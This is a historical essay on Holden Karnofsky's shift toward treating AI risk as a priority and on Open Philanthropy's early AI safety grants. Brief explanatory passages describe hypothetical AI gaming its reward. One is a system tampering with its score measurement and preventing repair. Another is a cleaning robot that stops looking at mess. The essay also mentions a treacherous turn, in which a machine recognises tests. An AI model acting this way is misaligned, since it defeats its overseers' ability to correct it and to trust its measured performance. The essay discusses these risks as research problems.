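Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about AI between 2012 and 2016, with much less evidence than Matthews, who changed his after the technology had arrived. No other change of mind in effective altruism redirected as much money. Karnofsky also left an unusually full record of it, including several documents from when he still thought the people worried about AI were wrong.

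In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky told donors that he did not see the Singularity Institute as a strong opportunity to do good, though he meant to learn more. The next year he asked the institute's representatives who endorsed their work. They told him about Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none, and become a donor (GiveWell, 2011). Karnofsky thought talking with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. When they talked later that year, Karnofsky set out a rebuttal of his own.

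### Tools and agents

Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He began with its plan to make AI "Friendly", about which he was more pessimistic than the institute. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked a formal argument that the machine was safe, he put the chance of catastrophe from switching it on above 90 percent, because people would be staking the world on an untested theory.

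He was more cheerful overall because he doubted that anyone needed to build such a machine. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. It plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but it has no goal that would be served by tricking him. He called software of this kind a tool, and software that acts on its own conclusions an agent. The difference comes down to one line of the program:

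1. Both calculate which action would do most for some measurable goal, given the available data.
2. A tool displays the answer and the reasoning behind it. An agent carries out the action.

Programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky expected the same to be true of very advanced AI. They could then ask a superhuman tool how to build a safe agent, and its answer would make the institute's earlier theories obsolete.

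He also thought the institute's case depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. Specialised programs might transform the world first, in which case working on Friendly AI in 2012 was a bit like trying to design Facebook before anyone had built a computer. He concluded that the institute's research would most likely have no effect. If it had any, it would probably increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

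Yudkowsky had answered a similar idea years earlier by arguing that a machine needs goals even to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague. Gwern gives a better, economic answer in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that systems which act and learn from acting will be more intelligent and more valuable than systems that only advise, so tools will lose out to agents. Karnofsky had considered a race to build agents, but he pictured a greedy programmer who ignored ordinary caution and would therefore ignore safety theory too. He didn't allow for respectable companies that build agents because customers want them. For a few years the best-known AI products were chatbots, which are fairly close to his idea of a tool, but by 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that worked for hours on their own.

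### Doubts about the institute

Much of the critique concerned the people who ran the institute. They named Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as supporters, but Karnofsky had seen no public statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific views. He wrote that the staff believed they had special insight into rational thinking, yet had achieved little and had passed up chances to test themselves. Someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, whose budget for the year was $541,080. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better option.

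Luke Muehlhauser, executive director for the past six months, read a draft and agreed with much of it, especially about the institute's past competence. He replied in the comments with a long list of improvements, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and several people to watch the bank accounts. He admitted that many of these came straight from a *Dummies* guide to running a non-profit, and wrote that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) defended the institute's mission but called Karnofsky intelligent and capable of changing his mind about "Big Things like this".

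In the same post, Karnofsky called reducing existential risk a relatively promising area for philanthropy and announced that GiveWell Labs would investigate it. His objections were to the institute's argument and to the assumption that donors had to support the institute because nobody else was doing the work.

### From San Francisco to Puerto Rico

GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked in AI. He had assumed that researchers ignored MIRI for good reasons. But his friends' colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, and didn't necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the danger. Karnofsky described this in September 2016, when he wrote for Open Philanthropy about how his views had changed.

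In January 2014, Karnofsky recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about existential risk. In the transcript, Yudkowsky asks how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI. "Less than Good Ventures has", Karnofsky replied, adding that his team would probably do something. He still criticized many of MIRI's supporters, who seemed to have gone straight from Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" to their conclusion without finding out how much other people were already doing. Yudkowsky agreed that this couldn't be right, and said he didn't think GiveWell should put all its money into AI either. Karnofsky later gave this conversation as one reason he stopped believing that MIRI's staff relied on Pascal's mugging. They expected to be able to argue for probabilities of at least 1 percent, and sometimes at least 10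 percent.

The same month, his staff started what GiveWell calls a shallow investigation, a brief look at a cause to decide whether it deserves a longer one. They spoke to a few AI researchers. In June Karnofsky wrote that the field might be inactive because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or might be inactive even though action could well help. He guessed that action could help, and hoped to make AI a priority if further work confirmed this.

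Karnofsky described the publication of *Superintelligence*, and the reaction to it, as the most dramatic influence on his opinion. But the book came out in July, a month after he had written down his guess, so it confirmed a suspicion he already had. He had skimmed it before publication and thought it made MIRI's argument more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Karnofsky had also thought that his distinction between tools and agents was probably the experts' unspoken reason for ignoring MIRI, but he noticed that none of the researchers who criticised the book used it, which suggested he had been wrong.

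The staff paused their investigation when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference. Reports from the meeting persuaded Karnofsky that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He recognized that the open letter did not endorse Bostrom.

Several slower changes pushed him the same way. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning made effective agents look easier to build than effective tools, and made a program's route to its answer look much harder to follow. A tool loses much of its safety advantage if nobody can follow the reasoning it displays. MIRI had also become better run.

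By early 2015 he had the opposite worry, that a bestseller, an open letter and Musk's $10 million might have convinced everyone else too, so the cause no longer needed him. Over the rest of the year his team helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's grants and then hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. They concluded that researchers were doing far less than they usefully could. Dewey knew the field well because he had worked at FHI and been a research associate at MIRI, but that background also made him likely to find that it needed more money.

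### What the experts' silence meant

In 2012 Karnofsky believed that any important topic would have a community of qualified experts. MIRI's staff didn't appear to be the experts on dangerous AI, so he concluded that the experts were elsewhere. He thought the best explanation for their silence was that they had strong counterarguments but hadn't bothered to write them down. By early 2015 he thought there were no such experts. The subject mixed technical and social questions, had no clear connection to any near-term problem, and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. Nobody he knew of had thought about it more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

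The experts' silence had never been good evidence, because they were likely to be silent whether they had an answer or had never considered the question. The useful evidence was how they responded once a famous book had made the question hard to ignore. As an invented example, suppose Karnofsky began 80 percent sure that good counterarguments existed. The chance that none would surface after the book came out was perhaps 20 percent if they existed and perhaps 90 percent if they didn't.

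- Good counterarguments exist, but none surfaces: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- No good counterarguments exist, and none surfaces: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

His confidence that good counterarguments exist should then fall to 0.16 ÷ 0.34, or about 47 percent. If the conference provided independent evidence of equal strength, his confidence should fall again, to about 16 percent. A person can therefore reverse an opinion like this within a year even if the original opinion was reasonable.

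The weak point is the judgement that no good counterargument surfaced. Critics did answer Bostrom, but Karnofsky did not find their answers compelling. Yet he had originally relied on expert opinion because he felt unqualified to judge such arguments himself.

Losing a reason to doubt a claim is different from gaining a reason to believe it. If nobody has studied whether AI will be catastrophic, the absence of a refutation shows very little. The people who had thought about the danger longest were mostly those who already found it alarming, since those who found it silly had worked on other things. By treating Bostrom and MIRI's staff as the nearest thing to experts, Karnofsky risked adopting that bias.

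In early 2016 his team asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and by May it had spoken to 25. About three-quarters of the conversations were with senior people. Most researchers had spent little time on the risks, which fits the idea that no field of experts existed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

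### At least 10 percent in twenty years

Karnofsky did not rest his public case on superintelligence. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. As that leaves a lot of room for argument, he added three more detailed descriptions and counted AI as transformative if it fitted any of them:

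- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, without help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a change.
- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology based on AI becomes the main cause of such a change.

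A system could meet one of these descriptions and still be worse than people at many things. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident of that figure and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more. Open Philanthropy later specified 2036 as the end date for the forecast and called the forecast "very contentious".

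Surveys of researchers were consistent with the estimate. In the survey Karnofsky thought most useful, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 percent chance that machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that most people had answered without much thought. Comparisons between computers and the human brain suggested that affordable machines might already have enough processing power, though power alone doesn't make a machine intelligent.

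Karnofsky relied more on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he called close friends. With three other early-career researchers, they drew up a list of the kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. The list didn't seem especially long, and further work on deep learning might deal with many of its items. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. Recent progress made this easier to believe. In a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below the 5.1 percent of a trained human.

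Past enthusiasm about AI had often ended badly. *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, a later Cold Takes summary by Karnofsky, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. He thought researchers had been fairly cautious since then, so he discounted their optimism only moderately.

Karnofsky also said his estimate would have been lower if the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied, if the advisers had given lower odds, if the surveys had pointed to a much later date, or if computers had clearly been decades short of the brain's processing power. But he had already said that he gave little weight to surveys and hardware trends, so in practice the estimate depended on six young researchers and their list. The list was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't check it, and he accepted that he couldn't expect to convince many readers.

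Still, he meant "10 percent" as a real estimate, and he gave comparisons so that even people who disagreed with him about AI could understand it. He gave no more than a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same for an extremely effective drug against a broad range of cancers.

### The case of May 2016

In a companion post for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority that year and compared it with other causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability.

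On importance, Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, but he worried about two kinds of disaster. One was misuse, in which a dictator, terrorist or other power-seeker would use advanced AI, or a weapon developed with its help, to do damage that might be permanent. The other was an accident, in which a capable system would pursue a badly specified goal, or fail to detect a change in its circumstances, in a way its makers hadn't seen in testing. Companies or governments racing one another might skip the precautions. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take measures to prevent it. This was far from Yudkowsky's position, so Open Philanthropy adopted the cause without agreeing with MIRI about how dangerous AI was. Karnofsky gave job losses a lower priority because they would probably come gradually and were already attracting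 more attention.

He thought the stakes were large enough to outweigh the low odds of transformative AI arriving within 20 years. If he had considered those odds negligible, he would still have worked on AI, but with less urgency.

Work on the risks seemed neglected because thousands of people were making AI more capable while a few small groups worked on the risks. Most of those groups had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on a similar scale. Karnofsky acknowledged that the big AI laboratories might do all the necessary work themselves.

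His main doubt had been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and it might be built with methods unrelated to those of 2016. He became more optimistic partly because he now thought it might come much sooner, and partly because researchers could show him problems they could start on. One was a flaw in reinforcement learning. A program that learns to play Atari games tries to get the highest score. A much more capable system operating outside the game might find a way to get a perfect score by tampering with whatever measures the score, and then stopping anyone from repairing it. It would be doing exactly what its programmers had specified. Tests on weaker systems might never reveal the flaw, because those systems couldn't carry out the plan. Even if work on such problems proved useless in itself, it would train people who could work on later systems.

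Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this area. Publicity about the dangers had already led to exaggerated news stories, which might bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. He also had few projects ready for funding. For 2016 he therefore committed mainly senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money, and he promised to review the decision after about a year.

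### Hits-based giving

GiveWell had become known for asking charities to prove that their work was effective, and no such proof existed for AI safety. A month before the AI posts, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Hits-based giving* why the Open Philanthropy Project would fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. He compared a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considered them equally good. In a talk that Open Philanthropy (2017) transcribed, he said that a donor who makes ten big bets can do very well even if nine "fail miserably and even comically".

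Karnofsky took his examples from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farm research behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a rich feminist, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He admitted that histories of philanthropy may leave out the failures, but thought one success of this size could make up for a great many of them.

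He had also become more willing to trust abstract arguments. In 2007 he believed that people mostly made progress by trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting, which nobody could do with an AI catastrophe. He was later impressed by reading about thinkers who had reached strange conclusions by simple logic and turned out to be right. His favourite was Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who supported equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. Such examples are weaker evidence than the farm research, because thinkers whose simple logic led them to foolish conclusions are less likely to be famous.

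Hits-based giving also makes mistakes harder to detect. Donors are usually suspicious of a project if it has little evidence behind it, most experts are unimpressed, or its main supporters are the donor's friends. Open Philanthropy expected some of its best grants to look like this, so none of these signs was enough to rule a project out. Karnofsky's safeguards were to study a cause deeply, find trustworthy people who knew it even better, and consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best. The last is especially important for AI. In his example, a failed grant wastes $1 million, but a failed attempt to make AI safer might also make it more dangerous.

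He did not want everyone to give this way. He still thought people with little time to investigate could very reasonably support GiveWell's top charities.

### Friends and housemates

Karnofsky volunteered that he thought his changing social circle had influenced him, but called it a relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from FHI and knew far more people in effective altruism than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky refused to stop taking advice from friends, because they included some of the people whose judgement he valued most. Instead, he and his staff would tell decision-makers about personal ties, look for opposing views and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

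The timing supports Karnofsky to some extent. Since 2007 he had known people who worried about AI, and he had disagreed with them for years. He thanked Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna for comments on a draft of his 2012 critique, so he was already consulting some of the same people when he reached the opposite conclusion.

But by 2016 Karnofsky's friends were involved in nearly every step of the argument. They told him what other AI researchers thought, and they supplied most of the evidence for the 10 percent estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) shows that the staff interviewed Steinhardt for their investigation of AI risk while he was also one of their science advisers. The 25 conversations with outsiders were a real check, but they took place about a year after Open Philanthropy had named AI a priority.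 Karnofsky himself listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

Karnofsky would probably have taken AI more seriously even with different friends, because the reaction to Bostrom's book and Russell's agreement with part of it were public. He would have been less likely to arrive at the same 20-year estimate.

### The estimate at the end of 2026

Half of the 20 years have passed, and AI is not yet transformative in Karnofsky's sense. It has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but it still doesn't do all the work of human scientists unaided. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Nor can AI do most jobs. In November, Anthropic reported that its best public model matched a human professional on 41.3 percent of the freelance projects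 in the Remote Labor Index, which covers only work that people can do at a computer. Productivity growth doesn't resemble an industrial revolution either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the same month that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent over the past year.

Even so, "at least 10 percent" now looks too cautious, if anything. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median estimate for full automation is 2040, put the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. That is twice Karnofsky's minimum, for a more demanding kind of AI and an earlier date.

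Karnofsky's forecast of at least 10 percent by 2036 is hard to prove wrong whatever happens. His reasoning is easier to judge, and it has held up well. He took seriously the possibility that a few general methods, mostly extensions of deep learning, would work across many kinds of task. Many people he spoke to at the time assumed that each task would need its own specialised insight. His advisers saw this coming earlier than most of their field. They were not entirely detached forecasters, though, because Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic and helped make the prediction come true.

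## Open Philanthropy's AI grants, 2016 to 2017

When Karnofsky made AI a priority in May 2016, he had few projects ready to fund and promised mainly his senior staff's time. By the end of 2017, the Open Philanthropy Project had recommended nearly $50 million in AI grants. Most of the money went to OpenAI, a laboratory trying to build the technology Karnofsky was worried about. The rest supported professors, graduate students, a law school and MIRI.

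The amounts and dates below come from Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and from accounts of individual grants published by Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. They do not include the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason University (Robin Hanson) | $277,435 | June 2016 | Study of a future in which many parties control advanced AI |
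| UC Berkeley, Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 | August 2016 | Launch of Stuart Russell's research centre |
| MIRI | $500,000 | August 2016 | General support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | November 2016 | Policy questions raised by progress in AI |
| AI Impacts | $32,000 | December 2016 | General support |
| OpenAI | $30,000,000 | March 2017 | General support, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
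| FHI | $1,995,425 | March 2017 | Financial reserves and new staff |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $25,000 | March 2017 | Time to plan a research proposal |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $1,337,600 | May 2017 | Research on reliable machine learning |
| UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | May 2017 | Fellowships and research on governing AI |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 | July 2017 | Technical safety research |
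| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $403,890 | July 2017 | Staff to help Russell's centre |
| Yale University (Allan Dafoe) | $299,320 | 2017 | Research on the global politics of AI |
| UC Berkeley (Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan) | $1,450,016 | October 2017 | Research on robots with badly specified goals |
| MIRI | $3,750,000 | 2017 | General support |
| **Total** | **$49,761,458** | | |

OpenAI received $30 million of the $49.8 million in grants, or 60 percent. Of the other $19.8 million, about $11.2 million supported technical research at universities, $6.3 million went to MIRI, FHI and AI Impacts, and $2.3 million to people studying policy or future scenarios. Most of the grants covered several years. OpenAI received $10 million a year for three years, while Russell's centre, the second-largest recipient, received about $1.1 million a year for five.

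Some of the small grants show that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work based on views it didn't share. Hanson wanted to study a scenario in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single group controls it. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's scenario, in which a leading project gains a decisive advantage. Open Philanthropy did not think Hanson's scenario was necessarily the most likely one, but he had a plan ready and would have turned to other work without the money.

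Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant to FHI, had worked there. He considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. About £1 million of the £1.62 million was for savings, because academic grants arrive irregularly and FHI could not promise jobs beyond the end of each one. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a fairly serious doubt that more money would buy much more of what Open Philanthropy valued, because Bostrom seemed to be responsible for much of FHI's most influential work, his own research already had funding, and he gave junior staff little guidance.

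### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Four of them were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work related to the paper, as MIRI (2016) noted when it announced its own grant.

The paper is about accidents of the kind Karnofsky had described a month earlier. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which might go wrong in several ways:

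- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, and nothing in its goal concerns vases.
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it stops looking.
- Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from very little feedback that it should throw away a sweet wrapper but not a phone.
- It experiments with new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
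- It learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

A graduate student could test a remedy for any of these problems on a small system. The problems don't depend on superintelligence, though Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware has much the same fault as the robot that breaks the vase. The paper was useful to a funder that wanted ordinary AI researchers to work on these problems, because they could do so without first accepting an argument about the end of the world.

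Several of the university grants fit this pattern. Levine and Dragan planned to study how a badly specified goal makes a robot misbehave, whether obviously or subtly. Liang's topics included machines that can tell when they don't know something, and systems that withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* reports his view that researchers could verify progress on these topics by experiment. He thought the results were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks too, but that this would be much harder to evaluate.

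The weak point of this approach is that a method for keeping a robot from breaking vases may fail on a machine clever enough to recognise a test. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an example of this kind of failure. Open Philanthropy could judge the quality of the work it was funding, but it had to guess how relevant the work was.

### Five results from MIRI

MIRI's main research programme, "Agent Foundations", used mathematics to study how a highly reliable reasoner would work. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but first tried to assess the quality of the research.

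MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts that mathematics already settles, such as a remote digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory has no room for such doubt, but a person or computer that can't do the calculation still needs a sensible way to assign odds to each possible digit. The fifth result was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own, which an AI would need to do before it could rely on a redesigned version of itself.

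Two of the four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as anonymous outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and wanted it kept confidential, so it presented the work in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

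The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the paper on self-reasoning, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy said the total was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years. This was a harsh judgement, since MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015. The sample was also skewed, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped to write.

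The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky had made AI an urgent priority because transformative AI might come that soon.

The four advisers had just published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so they were judging a rival to their own research agenda. The outside reviewers had no such stake, but they were mostly negative too. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the four advisers about MIRI.

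MIRI called the criticisms reasonable and disputed few of them. It had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they spent far longer talking to its staff. If that was right, the reviews were very weak evidence about its progress. But donors would then have to trust MIRI a great deal, since only people close to it could see the value of its work. MIRI's better reply was that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to the unpublished fifth result, which it considered much more significant.

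Open Philanthropy decided against the $1.5 million a year and gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, despite its "strong reservations". It thought it could defend any sum between nothing and the full amount, and chose the one that would most accurately signal its attitude. Several of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did, and the advisers and staff agreed that it deserved some support in recognition. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started. It thought differently from everyone else in the field, and few people were clearly qualified to say it was wrong. MIRI's senior staff had also given a lot of time to the review.

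MIRI's record as a publicist also counted against it. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it.

Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it would probably stop funding MIRI in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. In 2017 it instead gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the sum it had declined to give.

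The main new evidence was one very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's fifth result, by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a bet, and adjusts the prices so that no trader using a practical computer program can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount.

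Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on the balance of the advisers' views. But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was also less worried that a big grant would look like a big endorsement, because it had made several others in the field.

One expert's enthusiasm was weak support for a grant seven and a half times the size of the first. The grant makes more sense as hits-based giving, but a funder taking that approach can increase a grant after one good review and continue it after several bad ones. Open Philanthropy had at least written down its doubts beforehand, so readers could see how much it had changed its mind, and on how little evidence.

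### A centre at Berkeley

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was an easier choice. Russell was famous in the field, and Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes him as more focused on the risks than any other comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Open Philanthropy granted the center $5,555,550 over five years. Seven other professors joined as investigators or collaborators, including Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2008.

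The centre planned to study how machines could learn people's values. It proposed work on inverse reinforcement learning from text, video and direct observation of behaviour. It also proposed studying how to give a machine a goal that depends on words like "health" or "death", which people use confidently but define badly. The researchers also wanted to allow for people's inconsistency and limited time to think.

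Open Philanthropy could have funded some of this research without creating a centre, but it wanted one because it was trying to build a field. A student who became curious about AI safety in 2015 had few places to study it and might have had to hide the interest from a supervisor. A centre at a major university would offer colleagues, supervisors and a respected affiliation. Open Philanthropy was also studying how earlier philanthropists had built academic fields, and it had the impression that the successful ones had very often funded new centres. That is suggestive, but philanthropists may also have funded many centres in fields that never became established.

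Open Philanthropy had good reason to think its money made a difference, because Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity), but he had committed most of it or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but the competition was fierce and the decision was months away.

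Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's $1.1 million a year would cover 56 to 74 percent of the first budget and 16 percent of the later one. Its staff estimated a 50 percent chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their advisers. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, they renewed the grant in January 2021 with $11,955,246 for another five years, more than doubling the annual amount.

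In 2017 Open Philanthropy extended the approach to other universities. Its grants usually paid for part of a professor's time and the time of several students. Liang planned to spend about 20 percent of his research time on the work, alongside three graduate students. Levine and Dragan promised about 20 percent each, with four students. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most but chose not to set a fixed agenda. It recalled that Liang had once persuaded Dewey that a line of research Dewey had doubted was valuable.

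The grant to Montreal funded Yoshua Bengio, the most famous of the recipients. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $1.6 million to Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, whose laboratory it considered one of the best in the world for deep learning, and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. A commenter on the forum post *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier, and credited the Asilomar conference with changing his mind. Another commenter gave much of the credit to David Krueger, one of Bengio's graduate students, who ran AI safety meetings at the laboratory. Both explanations are second-hand, but if the one about Krueger is right, it supports the bet on students, because a student had helped persuade a professor before Open Philanthropy paid either of them to work on safety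 there.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI opened as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Its founders included Musk; Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; the engineer Greg Brockman; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher. After Musk sued, OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims that its mission was to ensure that AI able to outperform humans benefits everyone, and that Musk had pledged $1 billion in donations.

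OpenAI's founders knew the arguments about superintelligence. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, wrote that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's book and each met him at least once in 2015. But at its launch OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", which alarmed many people who agreed with Bostrom. If advanced AI is dangerous in the way a weapon is, giving it to everyone is an odd way to reduce the danger. Open Philanthropy also disagreed with the launch statement, though it thought wide distribution might turn out to be right. It was reassured when OpenAI later wrote that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons.

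OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a much larger grant of $10 million a year for three years, to spend as OpenAI wished, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

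Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that the case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, and DeepMind, which belonged to Google, had little need for charitable funding. It expected the partnership to increase safety work inside OpenAI and make such work more respectable elsewhere. It also hoped to learn more about the field and get to know leading researchers.

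The staff expected readers to ask why this grant was so much bigger than the rest. They answered that their work would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. They couldn't plan well for events more than ten years away, so they wanted to be able to respond to whatever happened. They were also comfortable with the grant's size because OpenAI had other donors and would not depend on Open Philanthropy.

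Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would be important. It made that forecast in March 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit only 15 months old, and based it on the same reasoning about deep learning that had shaped Karnofsky's 20-year estimate. But it doesn't follow from OpenAI's importance that giving it money made the world safer.

The grant also involved the closest personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in its AI work. Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy published these details at the end of its account of the grant.

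Disclosing its ties to OpenAI let outsiders discount Open Philanthropy's decision, but didn't provide an independent judgement. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI, for the view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. Before giving MIRI $500,000, Open Philanthropy had sent MIRI's papers to eight outside academics, but its account of the OpenAI grant, which was sixty times as large, mentions no comparable review. The two decisions were different, because OpenAI's skill at machine learning didn't need outside confirmation. An outsider might have been more useful in judging whether Karnofsky could influence OpenAI.

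### The dispute over the price

The blogger Ben Hoffman objected within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017). He was responding to people who had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3 percent of the billion dollars behind OpenAI. Hoffman argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval. In his view, Open Philanthropy was exchanging its reputation for the seat, and that reputation was worth far more than $30 million.

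Hoffman said the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he was right by a wide margin. The earlier grants, including the one to the Future of Life Institute, totaled less than $10 million, and the total would still have been smaller than this grant even with those made later in 2017.

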